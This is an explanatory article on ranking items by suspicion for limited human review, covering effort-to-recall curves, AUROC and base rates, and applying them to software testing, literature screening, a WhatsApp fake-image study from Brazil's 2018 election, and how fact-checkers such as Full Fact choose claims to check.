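# Ranking AI outputs for limited human review, and how far the analogy with fact-checking holds

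## What an effort-to-recall curve measures

Ranking for limited review means sorting items by how likely they are to be wrong, so that people who can inspect only some of them start with the most doubtful. Fact-checkers need it because far more claims and images circulate than they can look into. People who oversee AI need it because a language model, a program that writes text or code on request, produces answers faster than anyone can read them. For example, *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for code changes recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code: one billion in 2025, and 275 million a week by early April 2026. The paper attributes this growth to AI coding agents.

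Each item gets a suspicion score, which decides its place in the ranking. The score may come from a trained classifier, a model's own uncertainty, or something as crude as the item's length. Reviewers start with the highest score and work down until they have used up the review budget, the number of items they can inspect. The point in the ranking where they stop is the cutoff, and they do not inspect the items below it.

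Suppose a language model has produced 1,000 outputs, 30 of them are wrong, and reviewers have time to inspect 200. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 3%. The effort, the share of outputs that people inspect, is 20%. Recall is the share of all wrong outputs that the inspections find, and precision is the share of inspected outputs that are wrong. If reviewers choose their 200 outputs at random, they will find about 6 of the 30 errors, which is 20% recall and 3% precision. If they instead inspect the top 200 outputs in a ranking, and 18 of those are wrong, they reach 60% recall and 9% precision. They find three times as many errors as with random selection, although 182 of the 200 outputs they inspect are correct.

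An effort-to-recall curve shows this result for every budget, with effort on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. A random order gives the diagonal, finding 20% of the errors with 20% of the effort and 50% with 50%. A perfect ranking puts all 30 wrong outputs first, so its curve rises in a straight line to full recall at 3% effort and then stays flat. Real rankings mostly fall in between. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, calls the curve a cumulative gains chart, which marketers use to decide which customers to contact. Credit analysts, who rank borrowers by their risk of default, call it a cumulative accuracy profile. Researchers have also drawn it for WhatsApp images from Brazil's 2018 election.

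*The Gini-Bayes Connection* (Burakov, 2026) shows that the curve's slope at any point, multiplied by the base rate, equals the share of wrong items at that place in the ranking. In the example, the curve rises from 0 to 60% over the first fifth of the effort. Its average slope there is 3, which multiplied by the 3% base rate gives the 9% precision. Over the remaining four fifths, it rises by only 40 points, an average slope of 0.5, so about 1.5% of the outputs below the cutoff are wrong. A manager deciding whether to pay for more inspections needs the slope just past the cutoff, which may be well above 0.5.

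### AUROC and the cutoff

Many papers on error detection instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Because AUROC covers the whole ranking, including the part nobody will inspect, it is a poor guide to performance at a particular cutoff.

Shmueli gives an example with 24 items, 12 of them positive (the items the search is meant to find). One ranking has an AUROC of 0.938. Swapping two pairs of items raises it to 0.951, but a person who can inspect only the top seven then finds six positives instead of seven. In the example of 1,000 outputs, AUROC is even less closely tied to the number found near the top. A ranking that places exactly 18 of the 30 wrong outputs in the top 200 could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.49 to 0.92, depending on where those 18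 rank within the top 200 and where the other 12 rank below it.

### The identity behind the curve

A short piece of bookkeeping links effort, recall and base rate. Write b for effort, p for the base rate, R for recall, and F for the share of right items that reviewers inspect, which is to say the needless inspections as a fraction of all right items. Among N items there are pN wrong ones, and reviewers inspect R × pN of these. There are (1 − p)N right ones, and reviewers inspect F × (1 − p)N of those. The two groups together make up all bN inspections. Dividing by N gives

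b = pR + (1 − p)F.

In the example F is 182/970, or 18.8%, and 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.188 comes to 0.20, as it should.

F cannot fall below zero, so recall R can be at most b/p, and never more than 1. If 30 outputs are wrong, 200 inspections are enough to find them all, but with 20 inspections even a perfect ranking finds only 20 of the 30, or 67%.

The identity also gives the area under the curve, which is the average recall over all possible budgets. Moving one small step down the ranking changes effort by db = p dR + (1 − p) dF. Adding up recall over all the steps therefore gives

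area = p ∫R dR + (1 − p) ∫R dF.

The integral ∫R dR equals 1/2, because recall climbs from 0 to 1. The integral ∫R dF goes through the right items one by one and takes, at each, the share of wrong items that rank above it. The average of those shares is the chance that a random wrong item outranks a random right one, which is the AUROC. So

area = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC.

The area under the curve is 1/2 for a random order, whatever the base rate p, and 1 − p/2 for a perfect ranking. The arithmetic holds in Burakov's worked example, where 20 of 115 borrowers defaulted (a base rate of 17.39%), the rating had an AUROC of 0.7197, and the area under its curve was 0.6815.

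### Why curves from different datasets do not compare

Suppose the base rate in the example rises from 3% to 30% while the ranking stays equally good, so that it still reaches 60% of the wrong outputs after including 18.8% of the right ones. The identity then gives b = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.188, or 0.311. Reviewers now need 311 inspections to reach the same recall that took 200 at the lower base rate.

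| | 30 of 1,000 wrong | 300 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections needed for 60% recall | 200 | 311 |
| Precision at that point | 9% | 58% |
| Highest possible recall with 200 inspections | 100% | 67% |
| Area under the curve if AUROC is 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Area for a perfect ranking | 0.985 | 0.85 |

Where errors are common, the curve is lower and precision is higher, even though the ranking itself has not changed. The same tool will therefore show a more impressive curve when tested on rare errors than on common ones.

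Shmueli observed the effect in data from a Portuguese bank that had telephoned customers to offer a deposit account. About 11.7% of the 45,211 customers accepted. Shmueli trained one classifier on 70% of the records, then drew test samples of 5,000 from the rest, with 50 samples at each of three acceptance rates (5%, 11.7% and 20%). The classifier's curve rose more steeply at first on samples with lower acceptance rates, and the differences faded as effort grew. The remedy is to resample the test data to the base rate reviewers expect before drawing the curve.

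Another remedy is to divide the area between the curve and the diagonal by the same area for a perfect ranking. The result equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which doesn't depend on the base rate. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports a matching pattern across six models, where AUROC stayed mostly flat as the base rate changed, while precision moved with it. However, the rescaled number again describes the whole ranking and doesn't measure performance at the cutoff.

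Even AUROC stays the same only if the right items are of the same kind in both datasets. Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, tested models that predict which code changes introduce a security flaw. Earlier tests had compared changes that introduced flaws with changes that repaired them, in roughly equal numbers. Nguyen and colleagues added all the ordinary changes, which lowered the base rate in their Linux test data to about 0.6%. The average area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, fell from 0.805 to 0.017. Much of that fall comes from the lower base rate, since a random order would score only about 0.006. But AUROC also fell, from 0.853 to 0.681, which a change in base rate alone cannot cause. The ordinary changes were a kind of right item that had been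 absent from the models' training data. Training on realistic data did not raise AUROC either, as the average on Linux was then 0.641.

### Software testing and literature screening

Software testers have long used this measure to decide which parts of a program to inspect for defects. They usually count effort in lines of code and measure the share of defective parts found in the first 20% of the lines. The 20% cutoff is a convention, and *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) acknowledges that there is "nothing magical" about it. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) still uses it.

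A ranking can do better than chance when effort is measured in lines of code but worse when it is measured in items reviewed. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) gives a hypothetical project of 2,000 modules, 40 of them defective. Testers following a ranking inspect 600 modules, which hold 20% of the lines, and find 10 defective ones. Recall is 25%, slightly better than chance for that share of the lines. But the testers have opened 30% of the modules, and 600 modules chosen at random would contain about 12 defective ones.

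The effect is large in real projects. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2024) compared ranking rules across 72 datasets. Sorting modules by their predicted chance of a defect found 15.3% of the defective modules within 20% of the lines, probably worse than a random order, presumably because long modules are both more likely to contain a defect and slower to read. Dividing the predicted chance by the number of lines raised the figure to 58.7%, and setting a minimum value for very small predictions raised it to 60.5%. Inspecting the shortest modules first, without any prediction, found about 63%, but testers then went through 21 defect-free modules on average before they met the first defect, compared with about 2 when they sorted by predicted chance alone.

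Literature screening is the other established use. Researchers who write a systematic review, a summary of all the studies on a question, may have to sift thousands of abstracts for a few dozen relevant ones. They are looking for relevant studies instead of errors, but the curve is the same. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth, 2022) describes the usual score, "work saved over sampling" at 95% recall. This is the share of records left unread, minus the 5% that a random order would also leave unread at that recall. In the notation above, it is R − b, the height of the curve above the diagonal where recall reaches 95%.

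The tools do well by this score. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020), which introduced the screening program ASReview, reports savings of 67% to 92% over four datasets, with an average of 83%. According to *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, recent evaluations found savings of about 49% to 87% under benchmark conditions. These ranges are hard to interpret, though, because the score can never exceed 0.95 × (1 − p), where p is the base rate. In the 23 datasets that Kusa and colleagues examined, between 0.5% and 27% of the records were relevant, so the best possible saving ranged from 94% down to 69%. They conclude that comparing or averaging the scores across datasets makes no sense, although earlier papers had done so.

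Curves for two tools can also cross. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, tested a 30-line filter against an established screening tool on four collections of papers. On three of them, the filter matched the established tool's recall after people had labelled about a third as many records. On the fourth, the filter's recall rose faster but levelled off lower, so the better choice there depends on how many records the reviewers have time to read.

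### What a reader of the curve takes for granted

Anyone who uses an effort-to-recall curve to set a review budget makes five assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that every check takes the same effort, that a check always reveals the truth, that all wrong items count equally, that the labels are complete, and that future items resemble past ones.

Software testers count lines of code because some items take more effort to inspect than others. Kusa and colleagues also criticize screening scores for ignoring document length and the extra time it takes to read a full article instead of its abstract. The time needed to review AI outputs varies at least as much. A reviewer may check a date in a minute but need an afternoon for a long report.

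Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overlook one in five of the wrong outputs they read, the 18 in the example fall to about 14, and recall drops from 60% to 48%. Using experts does not remove the problem. When Tran and colleagues had two security researchers mark the vulnerable lines in 40 code changes, the work took about 80 hours, and agreement before discussion was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Tran and colleagues had also left out the changes where nobody could mark the lines reliably.

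The curve counts a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood as one error each. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) questions such equal weighting in screening, because a review can reach the same conclusions without some of its relevant studies, while other studies matter a great deal. Shmueli describes a version of the curve that adds up the benefit of each find and subtracts a penalty for each needless inspection, which answers the objection if someone can supply the values.

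Complete labels are probably the hardest condition to meet, because recall's denominator includes every wrong item, even those nobody has found. If the 800 uninspected outputs in the example held 10 more errors than anyone knew of, recall would be 18 out of 40, or 45%. Tran and colleagues show that such counts are uncertain for security flaws. Two automated methods that searched the same records for past repairs agreed on only 16, while one found 113 that no other method did and the other found 145. About 28% of the Linux flaws they analysed took more than five years to fix, so a recent code change that counts as safe may have a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) calls its figure "operational recall" because the researchers had confirmed 316 eligible records but had not checked the whole collection.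 OpenAI has the same problem when it monitors its coding agents and has to estimate what it missed.

Finally, a curve is drawn from items whose truth is already known, but people use it for items that have yet to arrive. Tran and colleagues account for this by sorting code changes by date, training on the earliest 75% and testing on the latest 20%. The screening studies that Kusa and colleagues repeated split their records at random, so they don't test whether a ranking holds up over time. A company that replaces its language model may change both the base rate and the kind of mistake, and it then needs to check new outputs and redraw the curve.

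## WhatsApp images in Brazil's 2018 election

In *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp* (2023), Reis, Melo and colleagues reported that a ranking could save fact-checkers up to 40% of the effort needed to find most fake images. They plotted effort against recall for images from political chat groups on WhatsApp, a messaging app that about 120 million of Brazil's 200 million people used at the time of the 2018 presidential election. The ranking clearly beat the method journalists were using in the test, but the labels and the test's design make it hard to say how much effort it would save on new images.

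### The WhatsApp Monitor

Only the people in a WhatsApp conversation can read its encrypted messages, so outsiders cannot see what is spreading. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported that the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa had been asking readers to send in suspicious messages. A team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais then gave journalists another source. Its website, the WhatsApp Monitor, shows what people post in public political groups. Anyone with an invitation link can join these groups, so the team searched the web for links and joined with five phones.

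The system described in *WhatsApp Monitor* (Melo, Messias and colleagues, 2019) downloads the groups' messages each day and merges copies of the same image. It recognises copies by perceptual hashing, which turns an image's visual content into a short code that is the same for every copy. It then lists the images from most to least shared. A journalist who clicks on an image sees the groups where it appeared and the results of a Google search for it. More than 100 journalists and three fact-checking agencies had access during the campaign.

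Sorting by shares leads checkers to images that many people have seen, but popular images are not always false. Reis and colleagues add that an image may be popular in the monitored groups but not elsewhere. They therefore trained a model to give each image a "fakeness score", a suspicion score that estimates the probability that the image is fake.

### The images and the test

The data consisted of 4,524 distinct images that 17,465 users had posted in 414 groups between August and October 2018. The researchers relied on existing fact-checks to label the images, a procedure described in *Towards Automatic Fake News Detection in Digital Platforms* (Reis, 2020), the doctoral thesis where the experiment first appeared. They collected over 100,000 images from the websites of six Brazilian fact-checkers and used perceptual hashing to compare them with the WhatsApp images. They also ran each WhatsApp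 image through Google's reverse image search and looked for fact-checkers' pages among the results. After confirming the matches by hand, they had 135 images that fact-checkers had rated fake, a base rate of 3%. They labelled the other 4,389 "unchecked".

The model used 181 features of each image. Of these, 139 describe content, such as the objects and faces in the picture and the vocabulary, grammar and tone of any text in it. Eight describe the source, including the first user and group to post the image and that group's political leaning. The remaining 34 describe how the image spread: how many users and groups shared it, how fast shares built up over periods from 15 minutes to five days, and how many web pages carried the same picture.

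Reis and colleagues tried three learning methods on these features. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network, here with one hidden layer of 100 units. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. For comparison, they also ranked the images by number of shares, as the Monitor did.

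The researchers split the images at random into five equal parts, each with about 27 fakes. They trained the model on three parts, chose its settings on the fourth and tested it on the fifth, rotating the parts so that each was the test part once. They then drew 50 lists of 200 images from each test part, allowing repeats and keeping the 3% base rate, so each list held about six fakes. The table shows recall averaged over the 250 lists.

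| Order of inspection | Top 10 of 200 (5% effort) | Top 50 (25% effort) | Top 100 (50% effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Number of shares | 17.6% | 53.0% | 74.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 21.6% | 50.4% | 74.4% |
| Support vector machine | 27.7% | 55.6% | 74.8% |
| XGBoost | 28.8% | 70.6% | 89.1% |

XGBoost put about 1.7 of the six fake images in the top 10, 4.2 in the top 50 and 5.3 in the top 100. Ranking by shares put 1.1, 3.2 and 4.5 in the same groups. Precision was low for both methods. Even in XGBoost's top 10, roughly 83% of the images had no "fake" label.

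The results depended heavily on the learning method. The support vector machine matched XGBoost in the top 10. In the top 100, however, neither it nor the perceptron did noticeably better than ranking images by share count, even though share count was one of their 181 features. In a separate test in the thesis, a support vector machine had an AUROC of only 0.46 on these images, slightly worse than random ordering, while XGBoost reached 0.82.

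The true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. Reis and colleagues give XGBoost's recall in the top 100 as 89.1%, plus or minus 2 points, which is about the margin one would get by treating the 250 lists as independent. But the 50 lists from each part reuse the same 27 or so fakes, and the whole dataset has only 135, a sample size for which the usual formula gives a margin of about 5 points. XGBoost's lead of nearly 18 points over the share count in the top 50 is large enough to remain clear after such a correction.

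The same kind of model would have been of little use as a yes-or-no detector. Reis found that XGBoost identified only 7% of the fakes when it was used to classify every image as fake or not. A ranking works as long as fakes tend to score higher than other images, even if no single score is high enough to justify calling an image fake.

### Where the 40% comes from

Reis and colleagues based their headline figure on a graph, which they read as showing that a checker who follows XGBoost's order finds 80% of the fakes after inspecting about 30% of the images, compared with about 50% for the other ranking methods. In a list of 200, that means 60 inspections instead of 100, which saves 40% of the inspections those methods need, or 20% of the whole list. A random order would need 160 inspections to find the same share.

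The recall figures in the text and the table of results differ slightly. According to the text, the top 40% of XGBoost's list contains roughly 90% of the fakes, but in the table the top 50% contains 89.1%. Recall cannot fall as inspections continue, so both figures can be right only if there were almost no fakes between the 80th and the 100th image on XGBoost's list. For the other rankings, recall at around 50% effort is 80% in the text but 74% or 75% in the table. The researchers may have rounded what they read from the graph.

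The table alone gives nearly the same saving. If straight lines join its points, XGBoost reaches 80% recall after about 38% of the images and the share count after about 61%, so XGBoost needs 38% fewer inspections. Both effort figures are probably a little too high, because real curves rise above such lines. Comparing the two methods at 74.4% recall takes less guesswork. The share count found that many of the fakes with 100 inspections, and XGBoost did so after about 60.

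Finding the last few fakes takes much more checking. Reis reports in the thesis that XGBoost could identify almost all the fakes if checkers accepted false alarms on about 55% of the unchecked images. The identity b = pR + (1 − p)F, with a base rate of 0.03, recall close to 1 and F = 0.55, gives 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.55, so checkers would have to review about 56% of all images.

Like other figures for the effort needed to reach a given recall, these count every check as taking the same time and every fake as equally important, whereas fact-checking organisations also consider how much harm a falsehood might do.

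### Fakes that nobody had checked

Recall in this study is the share of fakes found among those that agencies had already chosen to check. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that some "unchecked" images may be fake. Agencies may never have looked at them, or may have written about the story without publishing the picture, which left nothing to match. The thesis is more direct about the missing fakes: "we cannot comment on the recall of our dataset".

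A manual check from the same campaign suggests that many fakes had no label. Poynter reported that Lupa examined the 50 images that appeared most often in 347 of the monitored groups between 16 August and the first round of voting on 7 October. Eight were completely false, 16 were real pictures taken out of context, and only four were completely true. The rest were somewhere in between. So 16% were fake by the strictest standard, or 48% if out-of-context pictures are included, as they often are in fact-checkers' ratings. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) cites a similar check of the top 61 images, of which only 10% were true. In the ranking experiment, by contrast, only 9% of the five most shared images in each list had a "fake" label. The comparison is rough, since Lupa looked at the very top of the popularity ranking.

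Indian data show how much the matching method can miss. In *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?* (2020), Reis, Melo and colleagues applied it to both the Brazilian groups and groups from India's 2019 election. In India they found 205 fake images, accounting for 2,944 of about 810,000 image posts, or 0.4%. In *Images and misinformation in political groups* (2020), Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles studied a similar collection of Indian groups, but labelled samples of images directly, with journalists' help. They estimated that around 10% of shared images were known misinformation, and an earlier preprint had put the figure at 13%. Any other differences between the samples could hardly explain a gap of more than twentyfold. Matching probably worked better in Brazil, where the 135 fakes accounted for 6.5% of image posts.

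Missing labels could change the result considerably. Suppose each list of 200 contained 20 fakes instead of six, with the other 14 scattered through the ranking at random. After 100 inspections, XGBoost's recall would be about 61% instead of 89%, and the share count's would be about 57% instead of 74%. XGBoost's lead would shrink from 15 points to 4. But XGBoost may instead give high scores to unlabelled fakes, in which case some of its apparent false alarms are correct and its precision is better than reported.

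The labels also favour popular images. Agencies tend to check what has already spread widely, and three of them had the Monitor's popularity list to choose from. On average, people shared each labelled fake about 16 times and each unchecked image about seven times. This gives the share count an advantage in the test, because a fake that few people shared was less likely to get a label. The three learning methods also use share counts, so they have the same advantage. The test gives neither approach credit for finding an obscure fake that the agencies overlooked.

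### Web matches as labels and as clues

Reis and colleagues ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. The strongest feature was the number of web pages carrying the same image. The next two also counted such pages, one of them only on less common web domains.

False images may have more copies on the web simply because they spread further. The researchers found that fakes travelled faster, both on WhatsApp and on the web. But they used the same Google image service to count web copies and to find the fact-checkers' pages used for labels. An image with no copies on the web was therefore unlikely to be labelled fake, and a fact-checker's article showing the image may itself count as a copy. A high count may therefore partly reflect that someone has already checked the image. This is an inference from how the researchers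 built their dataset. They do not discuss the overlap or describe removing fact-checkers' pages from the count.

Results for American news in Reis's thesis fit this suspicion. Journalists had rated all 2,282 articles that the thesis covers from the 2016 US election, so the labels did not depend on web searches. None of the web counts was among the 20 strongest predictors for these articles. This is weak evidence, because news articles may spread differently from WhatsApp images. A better test would repeat the Brazilian experiment with web counts from before the first fact-check, or without web counts.

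Some of the other information behind the scores would also have arrived too late to help anyone choose what to check. The strongest predictor from within WhatsApp was the rate of sharing over the first three days, which a checker who sees an image on its first day does not have. The total share counts cover the whole period, so they include shares made after the fact-check. In their 2020 article, Reis and colleagues found that 40.7% of all shares of the Brazilian fakes came after a fact-checker had debunked them.

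### Mixed dates and familiar publishers

The researchers split the images at random, so each part contained images from August, September and October. A model could therefore be trained on images from late in the campaign and tested on earlier ones. Tran and colleagues prevented this in their study by sorting the code changes by date.

The same users and groups also appeared in both the training and the test data, and the features included which user and which group first shared each image. Ten of the 17,465 users were the first to post 23% of the fakes, and 44% of the fakes first appeared in nine of the 414 groups. A model trained on several fakes from one group could therefore give high scores to other images from that group in the test, but it would not have this advantage with a newly created group.

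It is again an inference that the random split inflates the result, and the size of any inflation is unknown. Reis and colleagues suggest leaving out source features when a user or group is new, but they do not report a test on later dates or unfamiliar publishers. The effect may be modest, since neither the first user nor the first group was among the 20 strongest predictors, although the group's right-wing leaning was. But when Reis tried hundreds of thousands of random combinations of features on the Brazilian and US data, features of the news source appeared in the best models up to five times as often as others.

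Related work suggests that performance would decline somewhat over time. Garimella and Eckles found that models which predicted misinformation among viral images in India were "brittle to shifts in content over time". Performance also varied by subject in the thesis, where the best AUROC was 0.87 on US election news but only 0.64 on health news, even though Reis trained separate models for each. For Brazil, the closest thing to a test on new material is a pair of screenshots from dates outside the training period. All the top images ranked by fakeness were known fakes, compared with four of those ranked by popularity. The screenshots show a single example that the researchers picked themselves.

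### Copies and repeat posters

Identifying copies of the same image made the checkers' work much easier. Perceptual hashing reduced the 34,109 image posts in the WhatsApp groups to 4,524 distinct images. This left 87% fewer items to consider before any ranking, a larger reduction than the fakeness score achieved. Each verdict also applies to every copy of an image, so 135 verdicts covered 2,209 posts.

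Merging images by hash can fail when the falsehood is in the accompanying message. One person may send an old photograph with an accurate caption, and another may present it as a picture of yesterday's protest. The hash doesn't cover the caption, so the two are counted as copies. This could matter in practice, because out-of-context pictures were common in Lupa's sample.

Checkers can also use the concentration of fakes among a few sources. Ten users account for about 31 of the 135 fakes, and nine groups account for about 59. Once checkers have found several fakes from one group, they have a reason to look at its next post. Reis and colleagues suspect that the pattern may reflect an organised effort to spread falsehoods, but they do not say how many of the unchecked images first appeared in the same nine groups. If those groups were just the busiest and also introduced 44% of the other images,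 checkers would learn nothing from knowing which group an image came from. Mistakes by language models can also share a cause, but reviewers cannot always see it.

### Since the study

A test on stored data cannot show whether fact-checkers would find more fakes with the new ranking. That would take an A/B test, in which some checkers receive the new ranking and others the old one, and researchers compare what they find. Reis announced such tests as future work in 2020. The 2023 paper still lists them that way, and no results appear to have followed.

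No one seems to have repeated the experiment on another election. The 2023 paper reports the same figures for XGBoost and for the share count as the thesis, so it does not independently confirm the thesis's results. Other researchers could rerun at least part of the analysis, because Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) made the labelled images public in *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp*.

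It is also unclear how much journalists used the fakeness score. Reis and colleagues write that they added it to the Monitor as an optional way of sorting images, and they link to a demonstration version. Melo, Benevenuto and colleagues had given more than 300 people access to the system by July 2021. But their 2021 paper, *Monitor de WhatsApp*, describes a score for the probability that an item is fake as something they still planned to study. *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0* (Silva, Kansaon and colleagues, October 2024) presents a rebuilt version that follows over 1,200 groups. It sorts items by number of shares, then by the number of users and groups that shared them, and the description mentions no fakeness score.

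## How fact-checking organisations choose what to check

A check takes hours, so fact-checking organisations want to check claims that matter, and they rarely aim to find as many false items as they can. Researchers call such claims check-worthy. The fakeness score for Brazilian WhatsApp images did not take check-worthiness into account.

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) lists ten factors in choosing what to check that fact-checkers have mentioned or earlier studies have identified. They include whether the claim is likely false, harm, spread, urgency, public interest and whether anyone has already checked the claim. Some factors can count against a check. The claim may be too difficult to verify, or a published check may draw attention to a falsehood that few people had seen.

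The company Logically Facts comes closer to the aim behind the effort-to-recall curve. It designed its "urgency score" to help checkers find new misleading content as fast as possible. Even this score accounts for novelty, so a false claim that someone has already checked scores lower than a new one.

### How Full Fact narrows the field

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses software to collect text from newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, social media and the record of parliamentary debates. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. More than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use the same tools.

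A language model first labels the type of claim in each sentence, which Full Fact says cuts the volume from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands. This step removes predictions because nobody can verify them yet. The software also assigns each article to one or more of 17 topics, such as health or education. Each claim then gets a checkworthiness score, an estimate of how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. Every morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims under each topic.

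Another tool looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. It converts sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. On its own, this method often confused different people or places, so the engineers added a component that recognises names and trained another model to predict whether two sentences match. More recently they added a generative model, which needs fewer examples and adapts more easily to other languages.

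Repeated claims take little work to correct and can still be worth correcting. Full Fact (2025) reports well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. The research is already done, so staff can quickly remind a politician or newspaper of the difference. If a curve counted distinct false claims, reminders after the first would add nothing to recall. They would all add to it if the curve counted every appearance of a claim, just as one verdict on a WhatsApp image covered all its copies.

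The software can also sort claims by potential harm. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, reports that it weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. Scoring how wrong a claim is seems to require at least a guess about its truth, yet Full Fact had said nine months earlier that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because no model can answer reliably. A guess does less damage in a ranking than in a published verdict, but it still affects which claims people read first.

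Fact-checkers make the final choice. Full Fact would usually check an error by the prime minister on national radio before one by a local councillor on local radio. Its staff also consider how often people repeat a claim, how much harm it may do, whether they can get it corrected, and whether readers have asked about it. They leave out opinions, which they cannot check. They also consider whether their checks as a whole cover a wide range of sources across the political spectrum, so after they spend a week on one party's claims, a claim from another party becomes more worth checking than an otherwise identical one from the first. A ranking that scores each claim separately cannot allow for this unless someone recalculates it after every choice.

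### What editors weigh against each other

For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a mainstream British news organisation in late 2021. The pandemic prevented them from watching the teams at work as planned, so they relied on what staff said about their meetings.

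Both teams decide which claims to check in a discussion at the start of the day. One news editor applies three tests: spread, severity and amplification. Spread includes whether a claim has crossed into other languages and whether people respond to it. Severity is the damage the claim could do, which depends partly on who makes it. Amplification is the risk that a fact-check will publicise the falsehood. If few people have seen a claim, it may be best to leave it alone, even if it is certainly false.

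Two claims about COVID vaccines show how spread and severity can conflict. Speakers on a national television programme said that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated. A fact-checker put the figure at about 36%. Many people heard the claim, but it supported sound advice to get vaccinated, so the fact-checker thought it less likely to do harm. A magazine article said that vaccines could not stop the virus from spreading. Fewer people would see it, but the fact-checker considered it more dangerous because the writer had built a careful argument from data.

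The magazine claim could also mean either that vaccination does not prevent every infection, which is true, or that it makes no difference to the spread, which is false. The team had to choose a meaning before anyone could label the claim true or false, and a dataset that records only the final label does not show that choice.

A claim's priority can also change while the claim stays the same. The news organisation followed claims about ivermectin, a drug that some people promoted as a COVID treatment, for months before publishing a check. The subject became urgent when people began rushing to buy the drug. A score based only on the wording of the claims would not have reflected that change.

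A data scientist at Full Fact told Procter and colleagues that he had always refused to write an algorithm to predict whether a claim was worth checking, because fact-checkers spent hours debating each choice. He described a tool that removed items such as sports results and celebrity gossip, then listed the stories that the most newspapers had covered. The list took about five minutes to read and had led to two or three published checks over the previous few months. By 2025 Full Fact was using a checkworthiness score, but its staff still chose what to check from the results.

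*Misinformation as a harm* (2023) supports the findings of those interviews with a wider group of 23 professional fact-checkers from around the world. They treated harm as central but usually chose claims ad hoc, so the paper proposes a structured set of questions to make their choices more consistent.

Liu and colleagues gave 16 professionals a prototype that ranked claims by four predicted qualities: whether a claim was verifiable, likely to be harmful, likely to be false, and of public interest. Sliders let the participants change the weight of each quality and see the ranking change. They found that the participants implicitly followed a hierarchy, considering some factors before others. If a claim has to be verifiable before anything else counts, a weighted sum is the wrong formula, because a high harm score could push an uncheckable claim to the top. Full Fact avoids this problem for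 predictions by removing them before it scores the remaining claims.

### Three questions about harm

Full Fact's harm score builds on a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) counts as harm only damage that others can verify, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or business losses, and not a false belief or a brief emotional reaction on its own. The model predicts a harm only if earlier research shows that similar claims have contributed to it. Users answer three questions in order.

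Fact-checking organisations first ask whether someone who believed a claim would misunderstand the facts in a way that matters. They drop claims that are only narrowly inaccurate. For example, a news report that names the wrong type of aircraft in a crash can still give readers an accurate idea of what happened, whereas one that names the wrong winner of an election misleads them about the result.

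Next, users ask whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. The number needed depends on the harm. Many thousands of Americans believed "Pizzagate", a false story about powerful people abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. A boycott needs thousands of people to hurt a large company. Users estimate belief from what people say about the claim online and elsewhere. Without such evidence, they look at features that make a claim more credible, such as plausibility, repetition and an apparently trustworthy source.

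Some falsehoods do harm even if nobody believes them, and users have to look for these separately. A false claim may distress a person with a history of trauma, or lure people into clicking a link that spreads a computer virus. A false number may also be used in an official procedure whether or not anyone believes it.

The last question is whether believers have the means and motive to act, now or later if people keep repeating the claim. A rumour believed by a few hundred people who live near the person it accuses could therefore deserve a check before one believed by a million, though sorting by number of shares would reverse that order.

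The opening question is hard to answer when choosing what to check, because only a finished check can show whether the claim is false. A six-month trial in 2024, which examined 100 false claims, dealt with this by using two questionnaires. Researchers from Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact developed them with Cunliffe-Jones, according to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* from CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute. The first has seven questions about what the claim could cause if it proved false. The second has 14 questions for use after the check.

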